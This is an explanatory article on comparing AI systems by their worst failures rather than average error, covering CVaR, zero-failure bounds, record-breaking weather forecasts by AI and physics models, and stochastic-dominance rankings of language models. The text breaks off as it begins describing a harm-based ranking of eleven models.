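# Comparing AI systems by tail failures rather than average error

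## Average error, tail failures and what a test of limited size can show

Evaluators usually rank AI systems by average error, which is the share of wrong answers or the mean size of the mistakes over a set of test cases. Averages are easy to estimate, but they can hide a tail failure, an output far worse than anything usual for the system, such as one lethal dosage among many thousands of sound medical answers. Two systems with similar average error can differ widely in how often they fail this badly, and a system can have worse tail failures than another despite a lower average error. Most of the tools for comparing tails come from outside AI. They include risk measures from finance and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record.

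Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found both patterns in simulated robots that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They ran each trained robot for 100 episodes and compared its safety violations with a limit of 25 per episode. Two training algorithms produced nearly the same mean number of violations, 52 and 55, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 134 under one and 229 under the other. A third algorithm had the lowest mean of the five, 19, which is within the limit. Its worst tenth still averaged 139, more than the 110 to 134 of three algorithms whose means were around 50. The low mean is less impressive because its robots scored about 3 on the task, while those trained with the other three algorithms scored about 25. Each figure rests on only three or four training runs.

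*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) analyzed 18,600 training runs that differed within each experiment only in the random seed. It found no correlation between a model's mean performance and its robustness to the seed among image classifiers, and a moderate correlation among forecasting models. The tail failures in this study are training runs that turned out badly, but a user who already has a trained model is more worried about inputs on which that model does badly.

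### Measures of severity

To compare tails, we first give each output or error a severity score, a number that is higher for worse results. It may be a forecast's error in degrees, a judge's rating of harm, or a sum of money. The average error is the mean score over a test set. If every mistake scores 1 and every other output scores 0, this is the share of outputs that are mistakes. A quantile is the score at a given position in the ranking of cases, so 99% of cases score no higher than the 99th percentile. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which some papers call TVaR, is the mean severity over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. When the share is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as the share shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the severity of the worst case. *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses this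 range to grade optimisation algorithms.

How often a system fails, how badly it fails when it does, and the worst failure anyone has seen are three different measures, though people often confuse them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents separately on the first two, with one score for the share of tasks that break no rule and another for the average seriousness of the tasks that do break one. The worst failure seen is a poor basis for ranking because it depends on the length of the test. The same system's worst failure will usually be more serious over a million cases than over a thousand.

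How accurately a sample estimates any of these measures depends on how quickly cases become rarer as severity increases. In an exponential tail, each added unit of severity divides the number of cases at least that severe by the same factor, so enormous losses are negligible. In a heavy tail, the number falls slowly enough that a few extreme cases can dominate the average. The standard example is a power law, in which each doubling of severity divides the number by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 or less, the largest losses are not rare enough to offset their size, and no finite mean exists. Even when the mean is finite, a sample average tends to miss it. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) notes that some power laws put 92% of observations below the true mean, so a sample average becomes informative only with orders of magnitude more data. One attempt to do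 better, from extreme value theory, is to fit a family of curves called the generalized Pareto distribution to the largest observations.

### Two systems compared

Suppose system A loses 1 unit in 5% of cases and nothing in the rest. System B loses 1 unit in 2% of cases and 1,000 units in one case per 100,000. A's mean loss is 0.05. B's is 0.03, with 0.02 from its ordinary failures and 0.01 (1,000 × 0.00001) from its severe ones. B therefore has the lower mean loss even when its severe failures are counted.

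Comparing the worst 1% of cases reverses the order. Every case in A's worst 1% has a loss of 1 unit, so A's CVaR is 1. B's CVaR can be calculated with a formula used in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), which divides the average excess over the 99th percentile by the share of cases in the tail, then adds the percentile itself. B's 99th percentile is 1. One case per 100,000 exceeds it by 999, so the average excess across all cases is 0.00999. Dividing that by 0.01 gives 0.999, so B's CVaR is 1.999, about twice A's.

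| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a loss | 5% | 2.001% | B |
| Mean loss | 0.05 | 0.03 | B |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 1 | 0.6 | B |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1 | 2.0 | A |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 1 | 11.0 | A |
| Largest possible loss | 1 | 1,000 | A |

The percentile cannot separate the systems because it ignores how bad the cases beyond it are. The row for the worst 5% is more misleading, since it looks like a tail measure but agrees with the mean. B fails in only 2% of cases, so its worst 5% includes all its failures plus some harmless cases, and the CVaR is just the mean divided by 0.05. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the same effect in language-model agents, where CVaR changes in exact proportion to the mean once the chosen share is wide enough to include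 all the failures. Here the systems' order flips at a share of 3%. Coakley and Gundersen mention 5% as the typical setting, but for systems as reliable as these it is too wide to isolate the tail.

Suppose an evaluator who knows none of this tests both systems on 10,000 cases. The chance that B has no severe failures in the test is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. B's measured mean is then about 0.02 and its worst 1% averages exactly 1, so B wins on the mean and ties in the tail. Nearly all the remaining tests contain one severe failure, which adds 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 to the measured mean and raises it to about 0.12. B then loses on both measures. A test of this size is unlikely to give a mean close to the true 0.03.

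### Average error against expected loss

If every mistake counts the same, B looks two and a half times as good as A. Expected loss weights each mistake by its severity, and on that measure B's lead is smaller, at 0.03 to A's 0.05. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) writes expected loss as the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, and the mean severity of that harm. An error rate measures only the first of these.

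*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the common argument that mainstream AI evaluation reports average-case performance, and that the mean no longer summarises what matters when losses have a long tail. This is a sound objection to average error but a weaker one to expected loss, because a mean that weighs severities correctly already includes the tail. For example, a third of B's mean comes from one case in 100,000.

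So part of the dispute is about how much weight to give severe failures. If B's severe failure counted as 3,000 units, the two means would be equal, and at any higher weight A would have the better mean, with no need for a separate measure of the tail. Scoring scales often don't allow weights that large. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, so one violation can count at most four times as much as another. On that scale, B's severe failures would supply about 0.2% of its mean. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would obscure. That is sensible, but their separate safety score is also an average, since it is one minus the mean of these capped weights.

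Another part is risk aversion. Over a million independent cases, A loses about 50,000 units and B about 30,000, give or take some 3,000, so an operator who bears all the losses should choose B. A customer with only a thousand cases loses about 50 units under A and usually about 20 under B, but B carries a 1% chance of losing more than 1,000. Someone who could not survive that loss may reasonably choose A despite its higher average loss. The operator's reasoning also no longer holds if severe failures occur together, for example because every user depends on the same faulty component. Srivastava asks for a separate stress scenario to cover such common causes, and would report a tail measure only where the evaluator can defend the loss distribution used to compute it.

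Evaluators who agree on the weights and on how much risk to accept still have to estimate how often B fails severely, and they will probably see no such failures in their test.

### The zero-failure bound

A clean test does put a limit on the rate. Let p be the true failure rate and suppose n independent trials produce no failure, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a result this clean would have only a 5% chance:

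(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this "rule of three" to surgeons who were claiming zero complications in their series of keyhole operations, and recommended it for n above 30. In Srivastava's figures, 29 trials without a failure bound the failure rate below 1 in 10, 299 below 1 in 100 and 2,995 below 1 in 1,000. Bounding it below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials.

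For B, 10,000 trials without a severe failure give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of such failures, thirty times the true rate. At 1,000 units each, failures at that rate would add 0.3 to the mean loss per case, so the test is compatible with any mean loss for B from about 0.02 to about 0.32. A has no severe failures, but the evaluator can't tell that from the test, which is compatible with a mean loss for A anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35. Because severe failures could add this much loss, the test cannot rank the two systems, even though B's measured mean is less than half of A's.

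A test that finds no failures is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when the rates being compared are higher. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how much such a result should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts without a failure cuts the odds of the higher rate nearly fourteenfold. If they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the same run cuts the odds by about 0.25%.

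All of this assumes that trials are independent, which is rarely true of test sets. Many prompts are paraphrases of one another, and a model that handles one tends to handle the others. Kaur applies the usual correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The correction is approximate, but related prompts certainly carry less information than the same number of independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

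### The cost of plain sampling

Comparing two small rates takes far more data than bounding one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases per system, when both rates are small. Kaur's exact figure for telling 1% from 0.5% is 4,670 prompts per system, already more than twice the size of the largest of the eight safety test sets in that audit. For 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 200,000, the formula gives about 4.7 million per system. Nearly all of those cases are uneventful. The evaluator is paying for some 47 failures from one system and 24 from the other.

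The relative error of an estimated failure rate is about one over the square root of the number of failures collected. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a single rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes 10 million queries, enough to produce about 100 failures. Software engineers encountered this problem long ago, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the point to a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini. Importance sampling can reduce the number of queries needed if someone knows where failures are common, because it draws cases from there and then reweights them.

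Deciding which outputs are severe failures may be harder than running the queries. If true failures occur once in 100,000 answers, an automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise about a hundred false alarms for every true failure. A judge that misses subtle failures would undercount them. Running more queries corrects neither error.

### The reference distribution

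A failure rate is defined only relative to a reference distribution, the stated population of inputs it refers to. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this idea from software engineering, where it is called the operational profile. Two people can run the same program and face different failure rates because one often enters inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. Zhao illustrates this with Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

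A language model's error rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so its error rate on a blend of the two could be anywhere between 9% and 45%. Kaur points out that rare failures may all come from inputs that the test almost never samples but users often send, in which case a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also measured the gap between tests and use by comparing two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the queries. However, those queries came from ordinary traffic, and test sets built to imitate attackers may resemble real attacks much better.

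The ranking of A and B therefore holds only for the mix of inputs behind the stated rates. If B's severe failures all come from one kind of request, a user who makes that request three times as often as in that mix has a mean loss of 0.05 under B, the same as under A. A user who makes it ten times as often has a mean loss of 0.12 under B, and a user who never makes it has a mean loss of 0.02.

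## AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a major real-world case where systems rank differently on average error than on extremes. Physics-based models forecast the weather by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones, and they produce forecasts with a fraction of the computing power. By 2023, the best of them rivalled or beat the physics-based models on standard average scores.

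Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether that success extends to weather beyond anything in the historical record. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES is widely regarded as the leading physics-based model. They measured average error by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Over all land outside Antarctica in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). For wind speed, all three AI models had lower errors than HRES at nearly all lead times.

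### The reversal on records

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the cases in which a record was broken. They took the records from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model and was also used to train the AI models. The heat record for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land cells, a quarter of a degree wide, is the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Cold and wind records are defined the same way. Any later value beyond the record counts as record-breaking, and the record stays fixed through the test year because the models were not trained on that year's data.

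By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of the year's temperature values broke a heat record. Evaluators seldom have so many rare cases, but the records are far from independent because a single heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

On these cases HRES had a lower RMSE than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in short-range forecasts. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme values in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather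 Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang said, "For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI."

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison on a coarser grid and gives the errors for two-day forecasts. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of checking the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. Scored that way, GraphCast and HRES have almost the same RMSE over all temperatures, 0.98°C and 0.96°C. On heat records, GraphCast's RMSE rises to 1.42°C, while HRES's falls to 0.87°C. For wind, both have an RMSE of 0.59 metres per second over all cases, but on wind records GraphCast's is 1.59 and HRES's is 1.16.

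### Why a forecast of the mean mutes extremes

In October 2026, two groups argued that this result is weaker evidence about extrapolation than it seems. They were Van Velthoven's group and Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), who said in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was not like for like. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the mean of the possible outcomes given present conditions. HRES is a physical simulation of one possible future, so it can reach, miss or overshoot an extreme, but it is not pulled towards the mean.

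Suppose a city's temperatures follow a bell curve around normal with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A physical model's runs vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.8 with the actual temperature. When a run shows 10 degrees above normal, the actual temperature averages only 8 above, because part of the run's departure from normal is error. Multiplying each run's departure by 0.8 therefore gives the forecast with the smallest mean squared error. Over all days, that forecast has an RMSE of 3.0 degrees, compared with 3.2 for the raw run.

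On days that turn out 15 degrees above normal, however, the run averages 12 degrees above normal and the mean forecast only 9.6. The RMSE on those days is 4.2 for the run and 5.9 for the mean forecast. The run passes 15 degrees above normal exactly as often as the weather does, while the mean forecast passes it only about a fifteenth as often. Yet the two forecasts contain the same information, since the mean forecast is just the run multiplied by 0.8.

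The calculation also reproduces the apparent cap. The mean forecast falls 5.4 degrees short on days 15 degrees above normal and 7.2 degrees short on days 20 above, so the shortfall grows in proportion even though the calculation includes no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that even a perfect forecast of the mean will, on average, fall short of outcomes selected for exceeding a threshold, and that for a given state of knowledge, raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. A model that cannot extrapolate would produce the same pattern, so growing underprediction does not favor either explanation.

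Correcting muted forecasts before scoring them helps separate the muting from a lack of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) replaced each forecast with a distribution fitted to the corresponding outcomes, assuming only that higher forecasts should mean higher outcomes. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. The correction was fitted and tested on the same data, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, not how well a correction would work on future records.

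### The forecaster's dilemma

Keeping only the cases in which an extreme occurred also makes it a good strategy to always predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named and analysed this defect.

Suppose the record in some place is 40°C, and on a set of days the best available information gives a 10% chance of 42°C and a 90% chance of 36°C. One forecaster always predicts 42°C, another always predicts 36°C, and an honest one gives the true probabilities, which have a mean of 36.6°C.

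| Forecast | RMSE, all days | RMSE, record days only | Threshold-weighted score, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 42°C | 5.7 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 10% chance of 42°C, otherwise 36°C | 1.8 | 5.4 | 0.18 |
| Always 36°C | 1.9 | 6.0 | 0.20 |

When forecasters are scored only on days that set a record, one who always warns of a record gets a perfect score, while an honest forecaster scores almost as badly as one who never warns of a record. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 cases. Adding 2.5 standard deviations to an ideal forecast raised its mean squared error from 0.67 to 6.96, but on roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the shifted forecast had an error of 1.61, compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecast.

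Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to address the dilemma. The first counted false alarms as well as misses, over a range of adjustments that made each forecast more or less extreme. The second selected cases by the forecasts instead of the weather, keeping those in which HRES and a version of GraphCast had both predicted a record. HRES did better in both checks, so its advantage didn't come only from predicting records too often. However, both results still depend on which dataset is used to represent the actual weather.

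### Scores with a threshold fixed in advance

The last column of the table comes from a score that avoids the dilemma. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The simplest example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

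The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a forecast of the whole range of temperatures:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, y is the actual temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The integrand at each z is a Brier score, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible temperature. The threshold-weighted CRPS starts the integral at a chosen threshold t, so it adds up only the Brier scores for z above t.

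With the threshold at the 40°C record, the honest forecast has F = 0.9 from 40°C to 42°C. It scores 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 on a record day and 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 on an ordinary day, for an average of 0.1 × 1.62 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.18 over all days. The alarmist forecast scores 0 on record days and 2 on ordinary days, for an average of 1.80.

The threshold-weighted score uses a threshold set in advance from past data and averages over every day, whatever the outcome, so a false alarm on an ordinary day worsens the score. Scoring only record days removes that penalty because the outcome then decides which forecasts count. The threshold-weighted score ignores everything below the threshold, so it complements the ordinary CRPS but cannot replace it.

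Researchers usually report such scores as skill, the percentage by which one forecast improves on another. The honest forecaster's skill over the one who never warns is 1 − 0.18/0.20, or 10%.

### Ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues applied these scores to ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same moment. The share of an ensemble's members above the existing record serves as the forecast probability of a new one. The researchers compared two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext2 had a Brier skill score of 24% relative to the ECMWF ensemble, and WeatherGen had 21%. WeatherNext2 scored 23% for ordinary hot weather in the top tenth of the historical range, so its advantage was no smaller for records.

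Both AI ensembles also made fewer errors of more than 2°C. This measure is closer to CVaR than the scores on record-breaking events, because it selects cases by the size of the error rather than by the weather.

They found that, depending on lead time, 39–45% of records lay above every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2. On 19 July 2022, for example, London was hotter than any ECMWF member had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. But these miss rates count only days when a record was broken, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to them too. An ensemble with a wider spread will miss fewer records whether or not the spread is justified.

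Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the ECMWF ensemble, based on its errors from 2018 and 2019. Its miss rate fell to 9–16%, as low as WeatherNext2's, but its Brier skill over the raw ensemble was only 14%, and it now predicted records too often. Records occurred 0.72 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the raw ECMWF ensemble and 0.97 times for WeatherNext2. The Brier score and these ratios are therefore stronger evidence in favor of the AI ensembles than the miss rate is.

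### Misses and false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the choice of metric had driven the dispute by changing only the metric and keeping the forecasts, records and verification data the same. It compared HRES with single forecasts from the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora for 2022. HRES ranked first on squared error over record days alone, as in the April study. On a threshold-weighted squared error over all days, HRES ranked last at longer lead times and Aurora generally ranked first. No model ranked consistently first on a threshold-weighted CRPS computed after correcting each model's calibration.

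The threshold-weighted squared error penalizes false alarms more than misses, which favors the cautious AI models. If a forecast is one degree above the threshold and the temperature ends one degree below it, the penalty is 3. If the forecast is one degree below and the temperature one degree above, the penalty is 1. The record-day error favors HRES because it ignores false alarms on ordinary days.

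For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES predicted 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora predicted 27 and raised 11. HRES therefore caught 26 more records but raised 88 more false alarms. Someone who acts on the forecasts exactly as issued should prefer HRES if missing a heat record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, the break-even ratio is about 2. HRES would probably be the better choice for issuing an inexpensive warning that could save lives, but it might not be for deciding whether to close a city's schools.

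Users can adjust forecasts before acting on them, though. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less, and that they differed mainly in calibration. If an AI model underpredicts extreme heat, a warning service could compensate by issuing heat warnings at a lower forecast temperature.

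### What counts as the actual weather

Instruments don't measure the temperature in every grid cell, so evaluators must choose a reconstruction to treat as the truth. The two common choices are ERA5 and HRES-fc0, the estimate of current conditions from which each HRES forecast starts. The two datasets often disagree about extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

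Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how much the choice of standard matters for single forecasts. The figures below are RMSEs for two-day forecasts in 2020. Every column uses ERA5 to identify the records, and only the standard for measuring errors changes.

| Cases | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against HRES-fc0 | HRES against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures (°C) | 0.98 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
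| Heat records (°C) | 1.42 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| Cold records (°C) | 2.00 | 2.51 | 1.69 | 1.25 |
| All winds (m/s) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Wind records (m/s) | 1.59 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.16 |

For temperature, each model has the lower error when scored against the dataset it is most closely related to, both on records and across all cases. The heat and cold results therefore do not show a weakness specific to extremes. On wind records, HRES has the lower error against either dataset, even though GraphCast has the lower error across all winds against ERA5. Zhang and colleagues had scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for operational use against one of the two datasets, HRES-fc0, and HRES did better there too.

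The case for the AI ensembles has the same problem. WeatherNext2 was trained partly on HRES-fc0, the dataset Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against in their main results. When forecasts were scored against ERA5, the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more neutral test, because neither AI model was trained on them directly, although HRES-fc0 and ERA5 both draw on them. Against these measurements, WeatherNext2's skill on records was 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Its advantage on heat looks real, but is probably smaller than 24% at three days.

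### Further beyond the record

A threshold set at the old record includes many cases that barely exceed it. Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold in steps when comparing four AI ensembles with the ECMWF ensemble, using ERA5 data for 2022. With the threshold at the record, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS for heat two days ahead was 18–34% better than the ECMWF ensemble's. The improvement was 55–62% when they raised the threshold above the record by two standard deviations of the month's yearly peaks.

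This evidence of extrapolation is weaker than it looks, because the number of heat exceedances had fallen from 5,129 to 28, and some of those were probably from the same heatwaves. The ECMWF ensemble was also predicting such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so a rival could score much better by raising fewer false alarms, as WeatherNext2 did. A good tail score can therefore come almost entirely from days without extreme heat. WeatherNext2's threshold-weighted score was 61% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, but its ordinary CRPS on the 28 exceedances was 18% worse. The forecaster's dilemma makes the CRPS comparison unreliable as a ranking, and 28 related cases would be too few anyway.

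Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, so results for cold and wind matter here. In two-day forecasts at the record threshold, all four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on cold, by 34–41%. On wind, three were better by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of one of Google's models, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts at two standard deviations past the wind record, two of those three were about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble. Zhang's result on cold therefore seems to apply only to single forecasts, while some weakness on wind remains even in ensembles.

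The April study's warning still applies to single AI forecasts taken at face value. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found the same split at 10 to 15 days ahead. The AI models generally had lower standard errors than the physics-based ones because their forecasts were smoother, but ECMWF's physics-based model predicted a larger share of heat extremes than any of the AI models.

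### Tropical cyclones and storms without precedent

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) ran AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 storms, they compared how much probability FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, and the ECMWF ensemble each placed on the storm's actual position. FGN did better on about 90% of the 41 storms that enough members of every ensemble reproduced.

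FGN located the strongest winds more reliably than the ECMWF ensemble did but underestimated their speed, while the ECMWF ensemble's average peak wind stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0's. FGN's better track would help in planning evacuations, but checking whether a roof will hold requires the peak wind. Because the study included only cyclones that formed and reached hurricane strength, it cannot show how often each ensemble forecasts a storm that never forms.

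A local record is a weak test of whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data, because a heatwave without precedent in one place may resemble heatwaves the model has learned from elsewhere. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly by retraining a model with the extreme storms removed from its data. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the AI model FourCastNet forecasts tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data include such storms. Physics-based climate models can simulate plausible storms stronger than any on record, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding those simulations to the training data.

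## Language models ranked by average harm and by their worst responses

No instrument measures how harmful a language model's answer is, so evaluators usually get severity scores from automated judges. Leaderboards then reduce these scores to an average or a win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. A win rate gives a narrow win the same weight as a disastrous loss. *Risk Assessment and Statistical Significance in the Age of Foundation Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the earliest rankings of language models to take the worst answers into account. The ranking uses stochastic dominance, a method from economics and finance that investors use to compare portfolios.

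### Stochastic dominance

Suppose we sort each system's cases from worst to best. System X has first-order dominance over system Y if X's severity is no higher than Y's at every position. Anyone who prefers less harm should then choose X, however they weigh mild harms against severe ones.

Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy because it compares running totals. Let T(p) be the severity added up over the worst share p of cases, divided by the total number of cases. X has second-order dominance over Y if T_X(p) ≤ T_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1. CVaR at share p is T(p)/p, so X's CVaR is then no higher than Y's at any level, including p = 1, where CVaR equals the mean. X may have more mild failures than Y, as long as the harm it avoids in severe cases is at least as large as the harm those extra failures add. Every risk-averse person would choose X.

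Real systems rarely dominate each other outright, and a finite sample cannot prove that an inequality holds at every p. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how far dominance fails, using a violation ratio:

ε(X, Y) = ∫ (T_X − T_Y)² dp over the p where T_X > T_Y, divided by ∫ (T_X − T_Y)² dp over all p.

The ratio is 0 if X dominates and 1 if Y does. X "almost" dominates Y if the ratio is below a chosen tolerance, and the researchers tried 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. The first-order version replaces T with the severity at each position in the list. A single tolerance may not rank a dozen models consistently, so the researchers also compared each model's average ratio against all the others, which needs no tolerance.

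To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they resample the scores 1,000 times and measure how much the result varies. They apply a normal approximation, divide the 5% error rate among all pairs of models, and rank the models by their number of significant wins. Their proof that the approximation works assumes that scores lie within fixed limits, which is true of many rating scales but not of heavy-tailed financial losses.

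### Dominance against win rates

Nitsure and colleagues applied the method to Mix-Instruct, a dataset with answers from 12 models to 5,000 test instructions. Eight automatic metrics compare each answer with a reference answer. The researchers converted every score to a percentile among all the models' scores and combined the eight percentiles with a geometric mean. These are some of the resulting ranks:

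| Model | Mean win rate | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Llama 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Flan-T5 drops from the middle of the list to the bottom. Nitsure and colleagues attribute this to its bad tail, which a win rate doesn't measure. But it already falls to 11th under first-order dominance, which they consider insensitive to the tail, so most of the drop may come from counting the size of wins and losses. When they ranked the models on each metric separately and merged the eight rankings, Flan-T5 came 5th by win rate, 8th by first-order dominance and 12th by second-order dominance, so the tail could explain more of the drop there. Scores based on ChatGPT's comparisons of the answers also put it 11th or 12th, so its low place does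 not depend on the automatic metrics.

The percentile step limits what this ranking can reveal about severe failures, because the worst answer in the dataset gets almost the same percentile whether it is slightly worse than the next one or a thousand times worse. The metrics also measure how far an answer departs from a reference answer, and such departures are often harmless. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) later extended the test to several metrics at once, so that it can account for bad scores on different metrics that tend to occur together.

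The toxicity test comes closer to measuring harm. Five models each wrote ten continuations for each of about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, and the automated classifier Perspective scored the results. Nitsure and colleagues give no win-rate ranking for this test, but the rankings by first-order and second-order dominance mostly agreed. The rankings depended much more on which text was scored. On toxic prompts, MPT-30B ranked first and Llama 2 70B fourth when Perspective scored only the continuation. The two models swapped places when it scored the prompt and continuation together.

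They did find reversals against another common summary, the mean score minus its standard deviation. On the classifier's "identity attack" scale, with non-toxic prompts, Llama 2 7B ranked ahead of MPT-30B by this summary but behind it by second-order dominance. The standard deviation is a poor measure of risk because it also penalizes unusually good results. Suppose higher scores are better, and one model always scores 1 while another scores 1 90% of the time and 11 otherwise. The second model is never worse, but its mean minus standard deviation is 2 − 3 = −1, compared with 1 for the first.

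### Average and tail harm in eleven models

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) ranked 11 models directly by CVaR. They gave each model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, many about demographic groups. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, judged each answer on bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (which covers unsound or misleading claims). The judges' ratings produce a harm score h between 0 and 1 on each dimension.

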